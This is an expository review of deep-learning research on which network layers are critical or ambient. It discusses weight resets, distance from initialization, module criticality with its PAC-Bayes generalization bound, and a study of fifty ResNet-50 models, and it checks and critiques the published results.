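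$$\|f(x) - f_d(x)\| \le K_d\,\|\Delta_d\|.$$

If the layer didn't move, the right-hand side is zero and the reset has no effect. If it moved only slightly and $K_d$ is moderate, the effect is small. But a large right-hand side doesn't mean the effect is large, because the actual change can be anywhere between zero and that value.

The limit applies to the output rather than to the error. The difference between two class scores can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the change in the whole output, so the network's answer for an image stays the same if $\sqrt{2}\,K_d\|\Delta_d\|$ is smaller than the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class.

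For a plain ReLU network without bias terms, we can write down a value for $K_d$. Let $W_j$ be the trained weight matrix of layer $j$. The layers below $d$ can lengthen the input by at most the product of their operator norms, since a ReLU never makes a vector longer. Changing the weights of layer $d$ by $\Delta_d$ changes its output by at most $\|\Delta_d\|_2$ times the length of the signal it receives. The layers above can enlarge this difference by at most the product of their own operator norms. So, with distance measured in the operator norm,

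$$K_d = \|x\| \prod_{j \ne d} \|W_j\|_2.$$

Chatterji and colleagues use a similar expression in a guarantee about the error of convolutional networks on new examples. The expression multiplies the distance each module moved by the operator norms of all the other modules.

Multiplying and dividing by $\|W_d\|_2$ shows how this limit ranks the layers:

$$K_d\,\|\Delta_d\|_2 = \|x\| \left(\prod_{j=1}^{D} \|W_j\|_2\right) \frac{\|\Delta_d\|_2}{\|W_d\|_2}.$$

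The first two factors are the same for every layer, so layers differ only in the last, which is the distance each layer moved as a fraction of its final size. The plots by Zhang and colleagues and by Chatterji and colleagues show absolute distances, so they don't test this ranking.

Even the relative distance gives a very loose limit in a deep network. Chatterji and colleagues report that the product of operator norms for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 is about $2 \times 10^8$. If a layer moved by 1% of its final size, the formula would allow the output to change by two million times the length of the input. The formula assumes that the signal at every layer points in the direction that the layer stretches most, which is very unlikely throughout a real network.

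Re-randomization in ResNets provides a real case of large movement with little effect. A fresh random draw is unrelated to the trained weights, and two unrelated vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the distance between them is about

$$\sqrt{\|\theta_d^T\|^2 + \|\tilde\theta_d\|^2},$$

which is more than the entire length of the trained weights. The ambient residual blocks nevertheless tolerated this replacement.

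### Two layers that move equally far

A constructed example shows that two layers can move the same distance and still differ completely in importance. Take a network without a nonlinearity whose output is $v \cdot (Wx)$, where $x = (x_1, x_2)$. During training, the weights change as follows:

$$W: \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v: (1,0) \to (1,1).$$

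After training, the lower layer computes $Wx = (x_1, 0)$, and the output is $1 \cdot x_1 + 1 \cdot 0 = x_1$. Resetting $W$ makes the output zero for every input. Resetting $v$ gives $1 \cdot x_1 + 0 \cdot 0 = x_1$, the same as before.

| | $W$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius distance | 1 | 1 |
| Frobenius distance / √k | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Largest single change | 1 | 1 |
| Operator-norm distance | 1 | 1 |
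| Output after reset | 0 | $x_1$ (unchanged) |

Three of the four distances are equal, and the size-corrected Frobenius norm is larger for the layer whose reset has no effect. The relative distance doesn't predict which layer matters either, since $v$ moved by 71% of its final length without making a difference.

The direction of the movement explains the result. The second entry of $v$ changed, but that entry multiplies a signal that is always zero. If $v$ had moved from $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$, also a distance of 1, the trained output would have been $2x_1$ and resetting $v$ would have halved it. Even then, a classifier that used only the output's sign would have given the same answers with or without the reset.

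The example illustrates the geometry of weights and doesn't simulate training. With these starting values, the gradient for the second entry of $v$ would be zero, so gradient descent alone would never change it. In a real network, weights can also move for reasons that have little to do with learning the task. Each small batch gives a slightly different gradient, and this randomness makes weights drift. Weight decay also shrinks weights at every step. One of the MNIST experiments in *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) uses a learning rate of 0.005 and a decay of 0.01. At those settings, weight decay alone would reduce the norm of a layer's weights by 39% over 10,000 steps.

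A better measure of movement would account for the layer's inputs. If $h$ is the signal that reaches layer $d$, the average length of $\Delta_d h$ over real examples shows how much resetting the layer changes its own output. In the example, this is the average size of $x_1$ for $W$ and zero for $v$. It still leaves out how the later layers transform the change, which the reset itself measures.

### The same resets with different distances

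Absolute distance has a further problem in ReLU networks: it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Take the network $f(x) = \theta_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_1 x)$, and at every checkpoint multiply $\theta_1$ by 10 and divide $\theta_2$ by 10. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, the two factors cancel and the network computes the same outputs. The outputs after a reset are also the same, because

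$$\frac{\theta_2^T}{10}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10\,\theta_1^0 x) = \theta_2^T\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_1^0 x),$$

and likewise for the other layer. But if both layers originally moved by 1, the first has now moved by 10 and the second by 0.1. Every reset has the same effect as before, although one distance is now a hundred times the other. Dividing each distance by the layer's size removes this particular ambiguity.

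*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) tests measures computed without data, from the singular value decomposition of each layer's weights. It checks whether these measures stay the same when a robust layer is reset, distinguish critical layers from robust ones, and predict the difference in performance between re-initialization and re-randomization. The paper applies both kinds of reset to many ReLU networks with five layers of 512 units, trained on MNIST, and repeats the tests on a language model.

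The first criterion is stricter than the distance hypothesis. If resetting a robust layer doesn't change the network's performance, it arguably shouldn't change a measure of what the layer contributes either. The paper's title states its conclusion and attributes the failure to a missing invariance, meaning that the measures can change when the weights change but the function doesn't.

### A layer can matter for one dataset and not another

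The distance hypothesis also assumes a single answer to how much a layer matters. Wang and Yang (2022), in *With Greater Distance Comes Worse Performance*, measured distance and the effect of resets in five-layer fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 10,000 epochs. They varied the width of the networks and the share of training labels they shuffled. They call a layer's distance from initialization its "utilization", and the change in a chosen measure of performance after a reset its "contribution".

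Deeper layers mattered more for the training loss as the share of shuffled labels rose. On test data, the early layers usually helped, but re-initializing deeper layers often lowered the loss. A deep layer could therefore help fit the training labels but hurt performance on new examples, even though its distance from initialization was the same in both cases.

Wang and Yang found that the distance moved by the final layers correlated with the gap between training and test loss. They compared the same layer across many trained networks to predict how badly each network overfits, whereas the distance hypothesis compares layers within one network to predict which ones matter. A final layer that moved far may be a sign of overfitting, which is a reason to expect that resetting it would help on new examples.

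### Direction and spectrum during training

Other recent work follows the weights through training without resetting them. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) compares the weights of ResNet-18's shallow layers at consecutive training steps, using cosine similarity. This is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and lower when they differ. The direction of the shallow layers changed a great deal from step to step over a long period early in training, which the paper interprets as a substantial reorganization. (The "robustness" in its title refers to corrupted images, not to resets.)

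These changes may not show up in the distance from initialization. A layer that moves 5 units in one direction and 4 units back has travelled 9 units but ends only 1 unit from where it started, so its final distance would make it look almost unchanged. Resetting the layer to its starting values can't show whether moving out and back mattered, because other layers may have changed in response.

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a 12-layer language model from scratch and tracked the Frobenius norms of the matrices in its attention layers, which combine information from different words. The norms were nearly identical across layers until about step 4,000. Between steps 4,000 and 6,000 they began to diverge, growing most in the later layers, particularly in the matrices that determine which words attend to which. Manna and colleagues interpret the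 divergence as the start of specialization.

A layer's weights can change direction while keeping their length, so their norm does not measure how far they moved. The cosine similarities between successive checkpoints are more informative, and they ranged from 0.94 to 1. If the length stays the same, a similarity of 0.94 means that the weights moved by about 35% of their length, since $\sqrt{2(1-0.94)} \approx 0.35$.

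The timing of these movements is harder to interpret. The checkpoints were closer together early in training, which makes early changes between them look smaller. The listed settings also raise the learning rate gradually over 32,000 steps, more than the 30,800 steps the checkpoints cover. Small early movements may therefore partly reflect small weight updates rather than a lack of learning.

Manna and colleagues also examined the spectra to check whether any layers had stopped contributing. The number of singular values needed to account for 99% of a matrix's squared Frobenius norm fell from about 590 to between 550 and 575, and the smallest singular values did not collapse to zero. They conclude that all 12 attention layers remained functionally active. But an untrained random matrix also has many nonzero singular values, so the spectra don't show that the network depends on what each layer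 learned. Resetting each layer to its values at step 0 would test that directly, and resetting it to the checkpoints around steps 4,000 to 6,000 would show whether the trained model needs the changes that came after the norms diverged.

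## Measuring how far a layer can return toward its initial weights

Resetting a layer fully to its initial weights may break a network that would still work if the layer were moved only part of the way back. Chatterji and colleagues built a measure on this idea after finding that distance from initialization didn't separate the critical modules of ResNet18 from the others. Their measure, module criticality, combines how far a module's weights moved during training with how much of that movement can be undone, and how much random noise can be added to the weights, without breaking the network.

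### One module on a straight line

Keep every other module at its trained weights, and place module $d$ somewhere on the straight line between its initial and trained weights:

$$\theta_d(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_d^0 + \alpha\,\theta_d^T, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the module has its trained weights, and $\alpha = 0$ is an ordinary re-initialization. Next, add to each of the module's weights a separate random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $L_d(\alpha, \sigma)$ be the network's training error, averaged over many draws of this noise. Module criticality is then

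$$\mu_d = \min_{0 \le \alpha,\, \sigma \le 1}\left\{ \frac{\alpha^2\,\|\theta_d^T - \theta_d^0\|_F^2}{\sigma^2} \;:\; L_d(\alpha,\sigma) \le \epsilon \right\}.$$

The formula gives the smallest ratio among all combinations of $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ that keep the average training error at or below a threshold $\epsilon$. Chatterji and colleagues set this threshold at 10% when they compared architectures.

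The measure can be pictured as a ball rolling through a landscape, where each location is a setting of the module's weights and the height is the loss. The trained weights lie on the floor of a valley, and a ball of radius $\sigma$ rolls from there toward the initial weights. If the valley stays low and wide, even a large ball gets close to the initial weights, and the module's score is low. For a critical module, the valley becomes too narrow or its floor rises before the ball arrives. The score is the squared ratio of the ball's remaining distance to its radius.

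Take an invented example of two modules that both moved a distance of 10. The first works with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, while the second needs $\alpha = 0.9$ and tolerates only $\sigma = 0.1$. If these are their best combinations, their scores are

$$\frac{0.2^2 \times 10^2}{0.5^2} = 16 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.9^2 \times 10^2}{0.1^2} = 8{,}100.$$

Distance is now one of three factors in the score. If the second module had moved only a distance of 1, with the same $\alpha$ and $\sigma$, its score would be 81, still five times the first module's. A module that can return all the way to its initial weights without exceeding the threshold scores zero, however far it moved.

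The ratio also avoids the problem of scale in ReLU networks. If rescaling makes a layer's distance ten times as large, the noise the layer tolerates also becomes ten times as large, so the ratio stays the same as long as $\sigma$ doesn't reach its upper limit of 1.

### Why a low score might mean better generalization

Chatterji and colleagues wanted the measure to explain why some networks do better than others on new examples. An untrained network has about the same error on the training examples as on new ones, because it hasn't used the training examples. If a trained network still works when its weights are moved back close to their starting values, it comes, in a sense, from a smaller set of functions and had less opportunity to overfit.

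The PAC-Bayes framework turns this intuition into a guarantee. It deals with probability distributions over networks instead of a single network, and the argument has four steps:

1. Choose a distribution over the weights, called the prior, without looking at the training data. Chatterji and colleagues use a normal distribution centred on the initial weights, which are random and so don't depend on the data.
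2. Choose a second distribution, the posterior, which may depend on the data. Theirs is centred on $\theta_d(\alpha_d)$ for each module, with standard deviation $\sigma_d$. Drawing a network from it means moving every module back along its line and adding noise.
3. Calculate how much the posterior $Q$ differs from the prior $P$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they are identical. If both have the same standard deviations, the divergence is
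$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_d \frac{\alpha_d^2\,\|\theta_d^T-\theta_d^0\|_F^2}{2\sigma_d^2},$$
which is half the ratio from the definition, summed over the modules.
4. Apply the PAC-Bayes theorem. For $n$ training examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of these examples,
$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_{\text{new}}] \le \mathbb{E}_Q[R_{\text{train}}] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

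The full proof allows the prior and the posterior to have different widths. Since the prior's width can't depend on the data, Chatterji and colleagues fix a list of possible widths in advance and accept a small penalty for choosing from it. A module with $k$ weights and a ratio of $r$ then contributes $k\log(1 + r/k)$ instead of $r$, and the new term is never larger.

The guarantee covers only the average error of networks perturbed by moving every module back toward its initial weights and adding noise. To extend it to the original network, Chatterji and colleagues assume that these perturbations don't improve the test error. They conjecture that this holds for almost any realistic data and any network trained by a known gradient-based method.

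The assumption is plausible because adding noise and partly undoing training should usually make a network worse. But it may not always hold, since resetting deeper layers often lowered the test loss in Wang and Yang's networks. Their result concerns loss rather than error, and they reset layers without adding noise, so it doesn't refute the conjecture.

### From single modules to the whole network

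Under this assumption, the guarantee for the original network $f$ is

$$R_{\text{new}}(f) \le \epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac14\,\mu' + \log(n/\delta) + \dots}{n-1}},$$

where the dots stand for smaller terms. To find $\mu'$, one moves all the modules and adds noise to all of them at once, and then minimizes the sum of their ratios. The experiments use a simpler quantity, network criticality, which is the sum of the separate module scores, $\mu = \sum_d \mu_d$. It is easier to compute because each module has its own search for $\alpha$ and $\sigma$.

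The simpler sum can differ greatly from the quantity in the guarantee, for the same reason that resetting layers together fails where resetting them one at a time succeeds. In the FCN 5 × 256, for example, each of the five upper layers would probably score zero or close to it on its own, but they can't all return to $\alpha = 0$ in the joint calculation. The sum therefore probably understates the quantity in the guarantee.

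Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, found a similar problem with a related measure. In networks trained to resist adversarial examples, they searched for the change to each module's weights that most damaged this resistance, limiting the change to 10% of the length of the module's weight vector. This measure doesn't use the initial weights. They then retrained the least critical module of a ResNet18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under attack stayed at about 53.6%, but it fell to 52.5% when they retrained the two least critical modules together. They point out that each module's score assumes the other modules stay fixed.

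The guarantee is also numerically too weak to be useful. Among the nine architectures that Chatterji and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, ResNet34 had the lowest network criticality, $1.7 \times 10^5$. With this value in place of $\mu'$ and 50,000 training images, the square root is about 0.92. Adding the threshold of 0.1 gives a maximum error of 102%, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any error rate.

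### Tests on different architectures

A measure can still be useful if it ranks networks correctly. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) describes a contest on predicting generalization, where the organizers asked entrants for measures that rank models by their generalization gap (test error minus training error). They thought the hardest part was finding a measure that still works when the architecture and dataset change.

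Chatterji and colleagues began with an easier comparison, between a ResNet18 trained on correct labels and one trained with 20% of the labels randomly corrupted. The second network had an error of 35%, compared with 4.62% for the first, and network criticality correctly ranked it as worse. But they also trained the second network without weight decay or the usual random flips and crops of the images. Either change could affect how far the weights move and how much noise they tolerate, so the difference in criticality may not be due to the labels alone.

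They then compared nine architectures on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Seven were convolutional: four ResNets, two VGG networks and DenseNet121, whose layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers. The other two were fully connected networks (FCNs) with two hidden layers each. The smaller FCN had layers of 5,000 and 1,000 units, and the larger had layers of 10,000 and 2,000. They trained each network until its loss fell below a value fixed for each dataset. The table ranks the networks by generalization gap and by criticality, both from lowest to highest, based on the published values.

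| Network | CIFAR-10: gap | CIFAR-10: criticality | CIFAR-100: gap | CIFAR-100: criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| ResNet34 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ResNet101 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| ResNet50 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG16 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| DenseNet121 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| VGG11 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Larger FCN | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Smaller FCN | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

On CIFAR-10, Chatterji and colleagues list ResNet34, ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG11 and the larger FCN as misranked, but their values seem inconsistent with this list. They count ResNet101 as correct, although it has the third-smallest gap and the seventh-lowest criticality. They count DenseNet121 as misranked, although it is the only network with the same rank on both measures. Some of the order by gap may also be due to chance, because ResNet34, ResNet101 and ResNet50 have similar gaps (6.3%, 6.4% and 6.6%).

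On CIFAR-100, the measure correctly ranks ResNet101 above the other ResNets. Its biggest mistake is VGG11, which has the lowest criticality of all nine networks but the largest gap of the convolutional ones. VGG11 also scores slightly lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, while every other network scores between 2 and 17 times as high. The only other mistakes are in how the measure orders VGG16 relative to DenseNet121 and the two FCNs relative to each other.

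Kendall's $\tau$ summarizes how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. Chatterji and colleagues report these values for agreement with the generalization gap:

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.16 | 0 |
| Squared distance, summed over modules | 0.38 | 0.33 |
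| Squared distance / σ², with α fixed at 1 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Network criticality | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The 0.38 appears to be an error, since the published distances give 0.33 on CIFAR-10 too. Dividing by the tolerated noise improves the agreement on one dataset and worsens it on the other. Both datasets reach a $\tau$ of 0.55 only when the modules can also move back toward their initial weights. This suggests that the ability to move back adds information beyond distance and noise tolerance.

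However, nine networks are a small sample for this conclusion. On each dataset, criticality orders 28 of the 36 pairs correctly and distance orders 24. Both measures get all 14 pairs that compare an FCN with a convolutional network right, but these are easy because the FCNs have far larger gaps. Among the seven convolutional networks, criticality orders 14 of 21 pairs correctly and distance orders 10. A random ordering of these seven would do at least as well as criticality about 19% of the time. Getting the same score on two datasets is somewhat more convincing than on one, but the architectures are the same and criticality misorders different pairs on each dataset.

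### Networks that differ only in width

Network criticality did worse in a further test, in which Chatterji and colleagues trained four versions of ResNet18 that differed only in width, each with twice as many channels as the one before. On CIFAR-10, the gap shrank from 6.27% in the narrowest network to 2.88% in the widest, while network criticality rose from $1.0 \times 10^5$ to $6.7 \times 10^5$. The measure ranked the four networks in exactly the wrong order, with a $\tau$ of −1. On CIFAR-100 its $\tau$ was −0.66. Summed distance and the other measures they tried also failed.

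One possible reason is that individual weights usually start smaller in a wider layer. Noise with the same $\sigma$ is then larger relative to those weights, so the layer may tolerate only a smaller $\sigma$, which raises its score. Summed distance also rose with width, from 1,409 to 5,365. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020) makes the more general criticism that it isn't clear how PAC-Bayes measures scale with the size of a network.

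The result also limits what one can infer from single resets. Network criticality rose with width in these four networks, even though the wider networks of Zhang and colleagues tolerated single resets better, which might suggest that it would fall.

### Following the optimizer's path

The straight line passes through weights that the module never had during training, so Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, also measured criticality along the path the optimizer took, using saved checkpoints. Without noise, moving a module back along this path is the same as rewinding it. They also allowed the path to start from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy instead of the last one, and made the noise proportional to the Frobenius norm of the module's weights.

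They applied this to a ResNet-50 trained to recognize five conditions in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. One version started from random weights and the other from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, so returning the second to its initial weights means restoring the ImageNet weights. The networks had no batch normalization, so outdated normalization statistics can't explain the results.

Both paths were informative, and the best checkpoint was a better starting point than the last one. Modules closer to the output had narrower valleys. Neyshabur and colleagues take this as support for the view that lower layers compute features useful for many kinds of images, while higher layers specialize in the task. When they reset modules completely, the pattern resembled that of earlier experiments, except that the final layer became critical in the pre-trained network. They had expected this because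 that layer started from random values even in the pre-trained version and had to learn to recognize the five conditions.

In the network that started from random weights, modules were more sensitive, and their valleys narrowed at a transition point and widened on either side. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that the module may have moved from one low-loss region to another during training, but they leave the question open.

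Total distance doesn't explain the difference in sensitivity between the two versions. On CheXpert, the pre-trained network moved further (4,984 compared with 4,174, according to the paper's appendix), but the other network's modules were more sensitive. This comparison is rough because the two networks started from different kinds of weights. The criticality results are heatmaps for individual modules, so they don't show whether the revised measure would rank architectures better than the original.

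### The straight line without noise

In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) tested a simpler version of the idea. They moved whole blocks of a ResNet-18 along the straight line, without noise, and compared the shape of the loss with the network's test accuracy under many training conditions. Most results are averages over ten runs on CIFAR-10.

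In some blocks, Vlaar and Frankle found that the loss fell steadily from the initial weights to the trained ones. In others it first rose, which they call a barrier. Barriers are a problem for the picture of a rolling ball because module criticality is defined using the error only at the chosen $\alpha$. A module that works at $\alpha = 0$ but fails halfway would still score zero, although the ball could never reach the initial weights. Chatterji and colleagues saw performance worsen steadily as they moved modules of their ResNet18 back toward the initial weights. They had trained it without batch normalization, and Vlaar and Frankle found that using batch normalization encourages barriers.

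When Vlaar and Frankle varied the training data, the networks with the highest barriers had the best test accuracy, and those without barriers had the worst. This is the opposite of what one might expect if weights that can return easily are a sign of good generalization. The result partly fits the PAC-Bayes guarantee, which gets weaker with fewer training examples. But removing the random flips and crops also lowered both the barriers and the accuracy, even though the number of original images stayed the same.

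Other changes affected the line and accuracy in different ways. For example, pre-training the whole network on ImageNet removed the barrier on the line for the full network and improved accuracy. Vlaar and Frankle conclude that the shape of the line does not reliably indicate test accuracy. Their results are evidence against using the line alone, but they don't directly test the full measure because Vlaar and Frankle didn't measure noise tolerance or calculate criticality scores.

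They also tested whether barriers appear when weights move a long way. They trained networks at fixed learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, expecting the highest rate to move the weights furthest. The loss fell steadily along the line from the full network's initial weights to its trained weights at every rate except 0.01, which also gave the best accuracy. So even for the whole network, the distance between the initial and trained weights didn't reliably predict how the loss changes between them.

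## Fifty ResNet-50 models trained in different ways

Vlaar and Frankle found that training conditions affect how the loss changes along the line between a block's initial and trained weights, so those conditions may also affect which layers are critical. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) tested this on fifty ResNet-50 ImageNet classifiers trained in different ways.

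Most of the models come from a collection that Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) built for a different study, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* They kept the architecture fixed because even a small change, such as a different activation function, can greatly affect performance. The training images are also nearly the same, although a few methods add a small amount of extra data.

A ResNet-50 has 54 layers with weights, not counting batch normalization: the first convolution (the stem), three convolutions in each of the sixteen residual blocks, one convolution on the skip connection at the start of each of the four stages, and the classifier head. Gavrikov and colleagues reset these layers one at a time, whereas Zhang and colleagues reset whole blocks.

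Each reset re-randomized a layer using the initialization scheme from that model's training. The study therefore can't show whether a model would have kept its performance if a layer had been returned to its original starting values, and it doesn't compare the results with how far each layer's weights moved during training.

### Measuring the change in the outputs

Instead of the rise in error, Gavrikov and colleagues measured how much a reset changes the probabilities that the network assigns to the 1,000 classes. If $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities for image $x$ before the reset and $\tilde p_d(x)$ is the list after resetting layer $d$, the measure is the average cosine distance over $N$ images:

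$$c_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(1 - \frac{p(x)\cdot\tilde p_d(x)}{\|p(x)\|\,\|\tilde p_d(x)\|}\right).$$

Since probabilities are never negative, $c_d$ lies between 0 and 1. The paper gives it as a percentage and calls it the layer's criticality. "Output change" is a clearer name here, because module criticality is a different quantity. Layers near 0% are ambient ("auxiliary" in the paper) and layers near 100% are critical, but most fall in between.

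Calculating the output change doesn't require correct labels, and it can differ sharply from the change in accuracy. In these invented examples there are three classes, and the first is correct:

| Before reset | After reset | Answer | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.10, 0) | (0.60, 0.40, 0) | Right both times | 0.11 |
| (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | Wrong both times | 0.74 |
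| (0.51, 0.49, 0) | (0.49, 0.51, 0) | Right, then wrong | 0.0008 |

Accuracy does not reflect the first two changes, one of which is a switch from one wrong answer to another. The output change is very small for the third, although the network now gets the image wrong.

The measure also depends on how confident the trained network was. With two classes, a reset that lowers the correct class's margin from 7 to 4 gives a distance of about 0.0002, while one that lowers it from 4 to 1 gives about 0.06. Training methods differ in how confident they make a network, so confidence could account for part of the difference between two models. This matters less when comparing layers within one model.

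For each reset, Gavrikov and colleagues used the same kind of sample, 10,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set, and averaged three trials with different random weights. The trials disagreed widely on a few layers of some models, with a reported standard error of up to 45%. That figure is probably a standard deviation, because three numbers between 0% and 100% can't have a standard error above 33%. If so, the highest and lowest trials in the most extreme case were at least 78 points apart, and whether such a layer looks critical depends heavily on the random weights.

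They left the batch normalization layers unchanged to avoid problems with how the signal passes through the network. Those layers' stale statistics may therefore account for part of the output change, and the size of that part may differ between training methods.

### Layers that every model depends on

The stem and the classifier head were critical in all fifty models, as one would expect, since no skip connection bypasses either.

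The first convolution in each stage was also critical in most models, with more exceptions in the deeper stages. The convolution on the skip connection was critical in every model in stage 1, but in later stages whether it was critical depended on the training method. These results help explain why the first block of a stage is so sensitive to being reset as a whole. Losing the trained weights on the skip connection is probably part of the reason, but the block's main branch often matters too.

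Pointwise convolutions, which combine the channels at a single position in the image, tended to be more critical than spatial convolutions, which also combine neighbouring positions. An exception is the stem, a spatial convolution that every model needs.

No layer was ambient in every model. The spatial convolution in the last block of stage 3 had an average output change of only 36%, but the change reached 95% in a model trained with the PixMix augmentation method.

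Gavrikov and colleagues contrast this with the earlier studies, but the results differ partly because the output change also counts changes that leave the error the same. The earlier results also varied between blocks. In the ResNet50 that Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet, re-initializing one block raised the test error from 34.74% to 38.54% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.36 points. That average excludes the first block of each stage, so some of the supposedly ambient blocks must have mattered much more than others.

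### How the training method changes the pattern

The table summarizes how each group of models differs from the baseline, a ResNet-50 with 76.15% accuracy that was trained with the original method.

| Training | Models | ImageNet accuracy | Early layers | Deep layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 15 | 54.53–75.81% | More critical in stages 1 and 2 | Stage 4 about the same or slightly less critical |
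| Augmentation | 18 | 60.18–78.09% | Varies by method | Some layers in stage 4 more critical |
| Self-supervised | 6 | 68.91–75.31% | Slightly more critical in most models | Many ambient layers in stages 2 to 4 in most models |
| Modern recipes | 10 | 77.55–80.34% | More critical, especially the first two blocks | Less critical |

In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial examples, and an attack budget limits how large the alterations can be. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the output change, averaged over all layers, grew in proportion to this budget. This held for both ways of measuring the alterations used in training. They conclude that networks use more of their capacity when trained against stronger attacks. This fits the earlier finding that harder tasks leave fewer layers ambient.

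The result for adversarial training is the most convincing of the four because it comes from a series of models with increasing budgets. Most of the other methods have only one or two models each. The three trials repeated the random reset but not the training, so they don't measure how much the pattern would vary between networks trained in the same way.

Augmentation also alters the training images, but without trying to fool the network. It usually raised the average output change a little, and every augmentation method raised the output change in some of the deepest layers. Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that this is because deep layers respond to shapes and early ones to textures, and these augmentations make networks rely more on shapes.

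The evidence from the other groups is mixed. Networks trained with modern recipes rely more on textures, and their deep layers are less critical, as this explanation predicts. But Gavrikov and Keuper cite several studies that link adversarial training to greater reliance on shapes, and adversarial training hardly changed stage 4. They had already measured this reliance for most of the models, so one could compare it directly with the output change in the deep layers.

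In the augmentation group, the PixMix models stand out for having the highest average output change of all the models and no ambient layers. One was trained for 90 epochs and another for 180, so training length is unlikely to be the reason.

In self-supervised training, a network first learns from images without labels, and the classifier head then learns from labelled ones. Models trained with three such methods, DINO, MoCo v3 and SwAV, had many ambient layers after stage 1. Gavrikov and colleagues take this to mean that these networks make their decisions in fewer steps. The model trained with a fourth method, SimCLRv2, had no ambient layers and a pattern somewhat like that of PixMix. Its accuracy is 74.90%, close to DINO's 75.28% and SwAV's 75.31%, so networks can reach nearly the same accuracy while depending on their layers very differently.

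Modern recipes combine many small improvements to ordinary supervised training and often use more epochs. Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that the resulting shift toward early layers may suit ImageNet without making the features more useful elsewhere.

Adversarial training, self-supervised training and modern training recipes all tend to make the early layers more critical. They differ mainly in the deeper layers, where adversarial training doesn't produce the same large drop in criticality as the other two. These results only partly match the paper's abstract, which describes adversarial training as having the opposite trend to the other two.

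### Predicting ambient layers from the architecture

In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues said that one can usually "identify ambient layers purely from the network architectures". They needed this for their generalization bound, which applies only if one knows before seeing the training data which layers are ambient.

A few layers are always critical in the fifty models, so the ResNet-50 architecture predicts those, but it doesn't predict which layers are ambient. The general type of training isn't enough to predict that either, since SimCLRv2 differs so much from the other self-supervised methods.

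The bound is still usable, because the exact training method is also known in advance. Zhang and colleagues point out that one can make $K$ guesses about which layers will be ambient and use the best, with a penalty that grows only with $\log K$. Each training method could have its own guess, but the guesses would have to come from other datasets, since a pattern found by resetting networks trained on ImageNet already depends on ImageNet's training data.

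The results might also be specific to ResNet-50. Gavrikov and colleagues presented the study at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024 and described it as ongoing. They planned to test newer architectures, such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers, and to check whether the critical layers change when the test images are corrupted. No such extension seems to have been published yet.

The closest recent work is *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which randomizes layers to test explanation maps, which show which pixels influenced a network's answer. Randomization degraded the maps more in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet than in one trained from scratch. Here too, the effect of resetting layers depended on how the network was trained, but a map can change even if the network's answer doesn't.

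### Does higher criticality go with better networks?

Gavrikov and colleagues compared each model's average output change with its ImageNet accuracy, using Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. Across all fifty models the correlation was −0.46, so models that depended more on their layers tended to be less accurate. Among the 35 models that were not adversarially trained, it was only −0.17. Two unrelated rankings of 35 models would give a correlation at least this far from zero about a third of the time.

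Most of the overall correlation therefore comes from adversarial training, which both raises the output change and lowers accuracy. Accuracy falls to around 55% in models trained against the strongest attacks. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that accuracy and criticality are unlikely to be causally connected.

They nevertheless suggest that higher criticality may go with "better" networks, based partly on the models trained with PixMix, which improves accuracy and several kinds of robustness. They also cite Chatterji and colleagues as showing that more complex networks, with higher average module criticality, seem to generalize better. But Chatterji and colleagues found the opposite, that *lower* network criticality goes with better generalization, as their theory predicts.

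The negative correlation across the fifty models doesn't confirm the original finding either, because the two studies measure different things. Module criticality depends on the layer's own initial weights, how far those weights moved during training, and how much noise the layer tolerates. The output change measures only the effect of replacing the layer with fresh random weights.

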